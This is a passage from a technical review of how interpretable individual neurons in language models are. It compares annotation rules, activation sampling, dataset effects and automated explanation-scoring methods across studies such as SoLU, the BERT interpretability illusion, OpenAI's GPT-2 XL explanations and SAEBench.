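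However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. If 95% of those tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts that the concept is present gets an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. The researchers also kept the best result over all layers and, for mixture-of-experts models, over all experts, which gave those models more chances at a high score. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a comparison on the same tokens.

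A high score also shows only that some neuron tracks a given concept, not that most neurons do. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined 1,000 experts from 100 toy models with known features, and under one standard initialisation 461 of the experts represented no feature monosemantically.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron. A gating network selects a few neurons from a very large pool, and in the largest models fewer than 0.1% of the MLP parameters are active on a token. With the same amount of compute, this design predicted text better than ordinary MLP layers. Giving the neurons their own activation function (ReLU, GELU or Swish) raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

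This design therefore improved performance, but the evidence for interpretability concerns groups of neurons. In a four-layer model of TinyStories, Schug searched for tokens that had activated a similar group of neurons to a given token. The search returned other animals for "dog" and other names for "Max", but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it. These groups could be meaningful even if no single neuron in them was, so the study can't be compared directly with an annotation of individual neurons.

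### Early and middle layers

Whether neurons are interpretable can depend on the layer, even within one model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven openly available Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In early layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed to detect two-word phrases such as "social security" almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably identified "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. Patterns in the weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers relied on superposition much more than the rest.

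Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a whole context. One fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in Go code. Even these neurons were hard to confirm as monosemantic, because the French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text, and no practical search can rule out a very rare second meaning.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic also found early layers difficult. They had made almost no progress on early MLP neurons in ordinary models, but they easily understood many early neurons in SoLU models. Three of these respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A study that samples mostly early layers could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that samples middle layers, and the activation function may change the size of the difference.

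### Neurons that recur across training runs

Two models can have the same design and training data and still end up with different neurons, because training starts from random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the layer, to remove matches that did not depend on the neurons themselves. They classed a neuron as universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

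Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium met this standard, about 1.3%. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular word or letter, others to the previous token, a grammatical form or a topic such as medicine. They were typically inactive but occasionally fired strongly, as a detector for one rare feature would. The inputs to the other neurons were usually roughly normally distributed.

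Because only 1% to 5% of neurons are universal, a label for one neuron usually can't be carried over to another training run. The share of interpretable neurons could still be higher, since two training runs could divide the same material into different but equally clear categories. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, and Gurnee and colleagues had to rely on automatic labels that left many interpretable neurons uncategorised. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the universal share rose with training, from under 5% after 100,000 steps to nearly 6% after 300,000.

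Gurnee's group raised the possibility that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, which would fit the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but has less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The researchers left the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

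### Are larger models less interpretable?

Among ordinary models, size made almost no difference to the share of neurons that passed the two-minute test. But scores for automated descriptions fall steeply as the model under study grows, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of OpenAI's experiments.

A lower score could mean that more neurons respond to several unrelated things, or that they respond to one thing that is hard to describe. Elhage and colleagues suggested the second explanation for SoLU's weaker gain at 64 layers: neurons in the largest model seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which annotators might not be able to identify in two minutes. But that should also have lowered the ordinary 64-layer model's pass rate, which hardly changed. The researchers also considered that SoLU itself might work less well in very deep models. Giving annotators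 more time with the same neurons would help separate these explanations, but the group did not try this.

Some evidence suggests that neurons represent narrower concepts in larger models. Elhage's group found cases where a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to split into separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a small model might use one neuron for all words in capitals, while a larger one might use separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. An annotator who labelled one of these narrower neurons "capital letters" would find many words in capitals that didn't activate it, even though the neuron had a single meaning.

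In that study, larger models represented a property with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons, while parts of speech hardly changed. Some simple properties of the text were easiest to detect in the smallest models. The average is hard to interpret because each probe uses the best neuron available, and the largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest. The best match for a concept could therefore improve with size even if the share of interpretable neurons stayed the same.

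Knowing what a neuron responds to may also explain less of a larger model's behaviour. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest.

When Gao and colleagues enlarged their weight-sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, the models became more capable and easier to reduce to small circuits. So the evidence doesn't establish that neurons are generally less interpretable in larger models. They may well be harder to describe quickly, but no experiment so far has separated that difficulty from a real increase in polysemanticity.

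### How much of the disagreement the model can explain

SoLU's gain of 25 percentage points and the Sparse Transformer's rise from 0.605 to 0.866 show that changing a model's design can make mostly uninterpretable neurons mostly interpretable, at least by tests that favour strong activations. But the conflicting reports of 2022 concerned ordinary dense models. Among these, OpenAI's automated scores fell steeply with size, while the share of neurons that people judged interpretable differed by only about two percentage points between the largest model and the smaller ones.

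Geva's Wikipedia model could still be an exception, since none of these experiments included it. If so, ReLU is unlikely to be the reason, because the dense models in the Sparse Transformer study also used ReLU and scored only slightly above chance. The model's narrow training data or whole-word tokens may explain the difference.

Differences between models can't explain the sometimes large disagreements about the same model. In the SoLU study, two of the three annotators judged about 40% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, while the third judged only about 20% to be. All three judged about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The third annotator seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. Changing the annotator therefore shifted the result for ordinary models by about 20 points, almost as much as changing the activation function. The estimated benefit of SoLU was about 20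 points for two annotators and 40 for the third.

The verdict on a single neuron can change with the sample of text. In a sample of 300 million tokens, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations, or exactly 80%, are on German words that begin with "Schönhe". An annotator who saw only those 20 examples could pass the neuron under the Anthropic rule, although its responses to unrelated phrases show that it is polysemantic.

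## Which text is examined: strongest activations, the full range and the choice of dataset

The same Pythia neuron looked different in the larger sample because its strongest activations there were on rare German words. To label a neuron from examples, a researcher has to choose a collection of text, a sample size and a range of activation strengths, and each choice can change the label.

### One unit, three apparent meanings

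In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues varied the text while keeping the model fixed. BERT is an early Transformer from Google that produces representations of text instead of continuing it. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit they studied, they listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most strongly.

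On the Quora questions, unit 221 in the last layer seemed to detect questions about what a song means, since its top sentences asked about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences were about events on a particular date, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections could have labelled the unit with confidence.

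To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
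|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit, after merging patterns with the same meaning. A unit with one stable meaning would have had one pattern. However, the average may be based on only a few units. The paper reports 25 annotated neurons, but that is the sum of its counts for the four collections, so it seems to count a unit once for each collection in which it was annotated.

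The first of three causes proposed by Bolukbasi and colleagues is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from BERT's representation of it, so the top sentences in different collections came from different regions of the representation space. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between pairs of collections. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the unit more strongly than any from the other, so the top ten from the pooled collections would not have shown the second collection's pattern.

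The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they can share a topic even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances among a unit's top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The match was better for units with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for units without one (0.010), although both scores were low.

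The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest 0.56.

A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 10% of sentences.

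The units did have some meaning, however. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the trends held only in some of the collections.

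### BERT's units were not MLP neurons

The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs for a special marker at the start of the text. Each coordinate combines contributions from many MLP neurons and from the attention blocks, like the coordinates of the toy block's output in the first section. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless cited the study as a warning about MLP neurons in Transformers.

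Such coordinates are not a privileged basis, which probably explains why random directions did just as well. MLP neurons do form one, so they might do better than random directions in the same test. The study therefore can't show how many MLP neurons would seem to change meaning from one dataset to another.

Its warning about the method still applies. If annotators find a pattern in the top ten sentences for four out of five random directions, finding a pattern for an MLP neuron is weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning. The Pythia neuron is more direct evidence of the problem, because it is an MLP neuron and its apparent meaning changed with the sample.

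How much a narrow dataset matters also depends on the model's training data. Geva and colleagues took all their examples from Wikipedia, but their model was trained only on Wikipedia. Text from novels or Quora would have shown how its neurons respond to unfamiliar material, which isn't necessarily what they learned to detect. A Wikipedia sample leaves out much of what neurons may have learned in a model trained on a broad mixture of text.

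### Why the strongest activations can mislead

The range of activations examined and the choice of dataset interact. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in a sample of text, with activations between 0 and 10, and 500 of those tokens are Korean.

| Activation | Firings | On Korean text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
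| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| 0 to 2 | 8,000 | 150 | 2% |

A judge who reads the text around the neuron's 20 strongest firings sees only Korean and passes the neuron as interpretable under either rule from the annotation studies, even though 95% of its firings are on something else.

Now suppose the sample contains only English. The 20 strongest firings are then the non-Korean ones between 6 and 8. If these are all academic citations, the judge will call the same neuron a citation neuron, and the evidence will look just as good as it did for Korean.

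Reading the full range avoids this mistake, but it can be done in more than one way. A judge will see about nine Korean examples out of 20 by taking four from each row of the table, but only about one by taking 20 firings at random. Taking equal numbers from each band of activation strength gives strong activations far more weight than their frequency would. Published studies have used both approaches, so two scores for "the full range" may not be comparable.

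Including weaker activations also makes a neuron harder to judge. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says that examples from further down the activation range are important for understanding a neuron completely, but that they often reveal a wider variety of behaviours, some related and others entirely distinct.

### The "left/right" neuron

Elhage and colleagues informally examined a "left/right" neuron in a real MLP layer and found a similar pattern, with much more unrelated text among its weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. They suspected that features matching a single neuron dominate whenever they are present, and that other features have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is active.

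The group later added a caveat about the two-minute test to their paper. They had hoped that neurons that are monosemantic when firing strongly would tend to be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least for models designed to make large activations monosemantic. They still thought consistent top examples could be informative, since these may mean that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than the others. But they no longer considered the test a good guide for designing monosemantic models.

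This casts more doubt on the 60% pass rate for SoLU models than on the 35% rate for ordinary ones, because SoLU was designed to concentrate features in large activations. Even so, 35% probably overestimates the share of neurons in ordinary models that are monosemantic across their full range, unless the two-minute limit made annotators miss many such neurons.

### Scoring the full range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues tried to correct this weakness in their company's earlier work. They divided the range between zero and a unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled equally from each. One author formed a hypothesis from the whole range and then scored how well individual intervals fit it, without knowing whether the unit was a neuron or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder.

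The score had a maximum of 14 points:

- up to 3 for the annotator's confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well it matched the tokens that the unit made more likely
- up to 3 for how specific it was

A unit could get a further point only if some of its effects on the predictions did not fit and the ones that did were clearly separate in size from the rest.

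The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a learned feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Comparing the median of 0 with the earlier pass rate of 35% does not show that including weak activations made neurons look less interpretable. A median of 0 means only that at least half of the neurons scored 0, and a third of all the neurons could still have passed the two-minute test. The new score also reflected a neuron's effect on predictions, and the model was different. Bricken and colleagues wrote that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the top examples, but they did not score the same neurons both ways to find out how many.

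Learned features also became less consistent at weaker activations. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. When the feature is barely active, 25% of the tokens are Arabic, and when its activation is above 5, 98% are. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a learned feature may point in a slightly different direction from the one the model uses, which would make its weak activations inconsistent. The Arabic feature would pass an 80% rule on its strong activations but fail on its weakest ones, so a standard that requires consistency at every strength would reject some of the best examples of interpretable units as well as many neurons.

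The group also ran an automated version of the test, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on 60 short pieces of text. Half of these came from across the unit's activation range. The rest were random text or contained the tokens that most activate the unit, in other contexts. An earlier automated method from OpenAI had used only the strongest examples and random text. For a unit that rarely fires, OpenAI's approach mostly tests whether a description can be used to distinguish strong activations from none.

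Claude predicted the activations of learned features much better than those of neurons. When the researchers reweighted the examples to match their frequency in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. In the random text, the average feature was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. Almost all the weight therefore fell on text where the features were inactive, and a description scored much lower if it predicted even a few activations that didn't occur. So a representative sample of ordinary text can be a poor test of what a rarely active unit responds to.

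### The same neurons on two samples

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most direct comparison, testing neurons and transcoder features on both kinds of sample with the same judge and task. They used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with gated MLPs.

In their test, called a sort evaluation, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) reads ten excerpts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, then assigns an eleventh excerpt to one of the two units. Guessing would be right half the time. Each excerpt is up to 40 tokens long and surrounds the token with the highest activation. Each configuration had 500 trials.

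In one version, the ten excerpts were those with a unit's strongest activations, and neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. In the other, the researchers sorted a unit's excerpts by activation, split them into ten equal groups and took one from each. The neurons' scores then fell noticeably relative to those of the transcoder features. The model, the units and the judge stayed the same, so the change must come from the sample of text. Researchers who used only one version could have concluded either that neurons are as interpretable as learned features or that they are clearly worse, depending on the version.

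However, the second version doesn't cover the full range of a neuron's activations. The researchers counted an activation only if it was among the 32 to 128 strongest in its layer on that token, which left out most weak activations. Including them would probably have lowered the neurons' scores further, although the paper doesn't test this.

High scores in the first version don't prove that neurons are monosemantic when they fire strongly, either. Suppose neuron A fires on Korean text and citations, and neuron B on recipes and weather reports. A judge could assign a new citation to A by noticing the other citations in its list. The task only requires telling two units apart, which can be easy even when both are polysemantic. Neuron 5039 in the same layer is polysemantic near the top of its range, where its strongest activations include both "red" and "transparent".

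### Do the weak activations matter?

One reply is that weak activations can be ignored because they have little effect on what the model does. An activation of 9 adds nine times as much to the MLP output as an activation of 1. Bricken and colleagues made a similar argument for learned features, and concluded that interpreting the large activations correctly matters most. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the predictions is almost exactly proportional to its activation. In deeper models, later layers can amplify or suppress a contribution, and the researchers acknowledged that the argument is not conclusive there.

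Thousands of weak activations may together have a large effect, even when each one has little. In the made-up example, taking the middle of each range as the typical activation, the 20 strongest firings account for about 1% of the neuron's total activation, and all the Korean text together accounts for 12%. The label "Korean text" would therefore describe the top 20 perfectly but miss most of what the neuron contributes. These proportions depend on the shape of the distribution, and real neurons may concentrate more of their activation at the top. One way to check is to weight each example by its activation. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic feature and found that Arabic text supplied most of its total activation, even though the weak examples were mixed.

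Shabalin and Piotrowski offer stronger evidence for the reply. They kept only the strongest neurons on each token and added a trained linear correction to the layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did. Without the correction, the predictions were much further off. Since they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, it may have made up for some of what the missing neurons contributed.

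SoLU models, however, recovered their lost performance once a LayerNorm could scale small activations back up. Elhage and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence that features hidden in small activations were essential to performance. Weak activations may matter less in ordinary models, which have no such LayerNorm inside the MLP block.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's reply also uses "strong" differently from the annotation studies. In those studies, a strong activation is one of a neuron's 10 or 25 highest in the whole sample, whereas in the reply it is one of the highest in the layer on a particular token. Gemma's layer 22 has 20,480 units when positive and negative activations count separately. If the 64 strongest are kept on each token, the average unit is kept on about 0.3% of tokens, or roughly 31,000 times in the 10 million tokens the researchers took their excerpts from.

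So even if the strong activations in this second sense account for most of the computation, a judge who reads ten examples sees only a tiny, unrepresentative part of them. The equal-sized groups in the sort evaluation came from this wider set, and the neurons did worse than transcoder features on those groups. The reply justifies disregarding a neuron's weakest activations, but not judging the neuron by its top ten or twenty.

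## Who judges: human annotators, language models and the random baseline

Two people can read the same text for the same neuron and disagree about whether the neuron has a meaning. In the SoLU study, one of the three annotators found a meaning in only about half as many neurons from ordinary models as each of the other two did. Even if each annotator had rated a different share of the 300 neurons, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. After unblinding the data, Elhage and colleagues thought that this annotator had applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations.

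Their 80% rule allowed this because it set no cutoff for the "strongest firings". An annotator who also counts tokens that activate the neuron more weakly is in effect applying a stricter rule.

All three annotators still judged more SoLU neurons interpretable than ordinary ones. A comparison between two models therefore depends less on the annotator than a statement such as "35% of neurons are interpretable", which depends heavily on who is judging. Studies with a single judge per neuron, such as Geva's, can't show how much a different judge would have changed the result.

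### Explain, simulate, score

A language model can apply the same procedure to far more neurons than human annotators can. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A person spending two minutes on each neuron would need about 10,000 hours.

As Bau Lab describes the method, the researchers first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text. GPT-4 read the ones that activated a neuron most strongly, along with the activation of each token, and wrote a short explanation. It then read other text with the explanation but without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. OpenAI calls this second step simulation. The explanation score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated activations s:

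r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

ā and s̄ are averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means a and s rise and fall together perfectly, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table shows a made-up neuron on five tokens, with simulations from two possible explanations.

| Token | True activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from "words about time" |
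|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noon | 2 | 0 | 10 |

For "days of the week", the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The explanation doesn't cover "noon", but this barely lowers the score because the neuron hardly fires there. For "words about time", the score is 40 / √(48 × 120), or about 0.53. Without "June" in the sample, the second explanation would score 0.76, although it would be no more accurate. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this kind of scoring, objects that simulation favours broad explanations for a similar reason. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

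OpenAI's main test used ten excerpts per neuron, five with its strongest activations and five random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random excerpts alone. Because the test computes a single correlation over all tokens, predictions can earn part of the score just by distinguishing the two kinds of excerpt. Suppose one excerpt has activations (0, 0, 8, 0) and another has (0, 0, 0, 0). Predicting 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though these predictions don't identify which token activates the neuron.

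OpenAI also had a more direct test that required more computation. It replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones in GPT-2 XL and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An explanation scored 1 if the predictions stayed the same, and 0 if the simulated activations preserved them no better than the neuron's average activation did. OpenAI mostly reported correlations because they seemed a reasonable proxy for this test.

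### The scores for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, but under 1% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting, and also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and later layers generally scored lower.

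A low score doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic, or even that its meaning is hard to put into words. GPT-4 could have written a bad explanation, or the simulator could have misapplied a good one. GPT-4 was worse than people at both writing explanations and simulating activations. Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable explainer, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

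One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the judge was not the main reason most neurons scored badly. Starting from random directions in layer 10, the researchers repeatedly wrote an explanation for each direction and then adjusted the direction to fit it better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. GPT-4 could therefore explain and simulate some directions in that layer well. The comparison favours the directions, however, because the researchers optimised them for the score.

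In OpenAI's published files, each neuron's five strongest excerpts come before the five random ones. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 neurons and found that a rule based only on this order scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so its score may be slightly too high. Even so, a score of around 0.2 on this test is no evidence that an explanation is right. This conclusion does not cover the neurons that reached 0.8, which other researchers examined separately.

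### Whether high-scoring explanations hold up

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

To test the first half of the claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. For the second half, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each one fitted. The researchers checked the test sets by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

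On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, the F1 score was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But they were often wrong in detail. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet and pink" but not "magenta".

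The test counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations from the strongest activations. Some of the examples the explanations missed may have been weak activations, which would make the 50% recall lower than it would be on strong activations alone. The zero threshold can't explain why precision was only 64%, because counting weak activations makes it easier for a neuron to count as firing.

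Huang and colleagues explain how such errors can survive OpenAI's test. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if the test includes "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains that year, there is a 1 − 0.999⁵ chance, or about 0.5%, that it appears in at least one of the five random excerpts. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

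Rare text can also make a test useless. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample may contain neither, leaving no active text on which to check an explanation.

Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between GPT-4 score and F1 score was −0.1, so ranking the top-scoring explanations by GPT-4 score wouldn't identify the most accurate ones. All 300 had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still be informative over its full range.

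Judges also have to interpret the wording of explanations. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Two judges could accept the same explanation and still disagree about whether a given activation fits it.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose groups of neurons for concepts such as numbers and places, and replaced their activations with those from a different input. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations influenced the output no more than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger influence, so useful neurons existed but the explanations were not a reliable way to find them.

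### Later explainers

Researchers have since replaced GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 with newer models and have also changed the method. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows several explanations per neuron. GPT-4o describes the text that strongly activates a neuron and splits the descriptions into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one explanation from each group in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A fine-tuned Llama model simulates the neuron's activations to score the candidates.

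| Model | Average score by layer | Average number of meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

Adding the rewriting raised the system's scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Some of that gain may come from fitting the simulator rather than the neuron, since the system keeps whichever candidate the simulator scores highest.

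These scores are much higher than the average of about 0.15 in GPT-2 XL, but the difference doesn't measure how much explainers have improved. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, not a random sample, and used a different simulator and different text. Their scoring formula also matches each explanation to the text for its own meaning, which is easier than predicting everything a neuron does.

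The number of meanings a system finds for a neuron depends on how it splits its descriptions. An earlier explainer gave one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B a single description, names of particular American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gives it three: the token "Rolla", towns associated with notable institutions, and any town in the world. Rolla fits all three, so they are hardly three unrelated meanings. A researcher who relied on NeuronScope's count would call this neuron polysemantic, but one who read the earlier description might call it a detector of American university towns.

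### How repeatable the scores are

Even with a good explainer, a single unit's score can change when the researcher repeats the measurement. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time but always using Gemini Flash as the scorer.

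They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that reflected stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and they consider values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results for simulation and for detection, a cheaper test in which the judge only decides which texts activate the feature.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
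|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Changing the explainer mattered less than drawing another random sample from the same collection of text. With a new sample, the simulation scores of individual features were essentially unrelated to their earlier scores. Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score for Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

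The study did not include MLP neurons, but researchers score neurons with the same procedures. If neurons behave similarly, an average over hundreds of them can be informative even when each neuron's score is mostly noise. But averaging does not remove bias in the test, so the averages can all be too high or too low.

### Neurons and SAE features under the same judge

Ye and colleagues used a set of tests called *SAEBench* (2025) to compare average scores for neurons and learned features. In its interpretability test, a language model describes a neuron or feature based on text that activates it, then predicts which of 14 new pieces of text activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o for both steps.

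They tested neurons first with all activations and then with only the ten largest on each token, which removes weak activations that a short description rarely covers. For comparison, they also tested MLP layers with random weights.

| Unit | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations | 0.772 | 0.807 |
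| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |

On Gemma, the random layer scores 0.679. The neurons score 0.031 higher than that and the SAE features 0.103 higher, so the neurons have only about 30% of the SAE features' advantage over random weights. On Llama, they have about 59%. The gap on Gemma looks much smaller without the random baseline, because the neurons' raw score is 91% of the SAE features' score.

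The neurons nearly match the SAE features in both models when Ye and colleagues keep only the ten largest activations per token. However, ten neurons per token account for only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Ye and colleagues did not apply the same cut-off to the random layer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a random layer would also show.

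The margins of error make even these comparisons uncertain. Ye and colleagues give margins of about ±0.25 for the scores and describe them as two standard errors of the mean. If that description is correct, the margins are too wide to distinguish any two rows of the table. They may instead reflect how much individual units differ.

A judge who ignores the description can also score higher than one might expect. *SAEBench* shows the judge ten random pieces of text, two with the strongest activations and two sampled in proportion to activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that the judge may answer that none of them activates the unit. If the ten random pieces are all inactive, a judge who always gives this answer is right about 10 of the 14 pieces and scores 0.714, slightly above the neurons on Gemma. Ye and colleagues describe the test as having exactly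 two active pieces, in which case the same answer would score 0.857, higher than any average in the table.

A judge would do best by always answering "all" for a neuron that is active in nearly every piece of text. The score for a constant answer therefore depends on how often a unit fires, and may differ between neurons and SAE features. Without that baseline for each kind of unit, a score of 0.7 or 0.8 is weak evidence of how well the descriptions work.

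Model size affected scores less on this test than on OpenAI's. Across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the neurons' average score fell only from 0.727 in the smallest to 0.693 in the largest.

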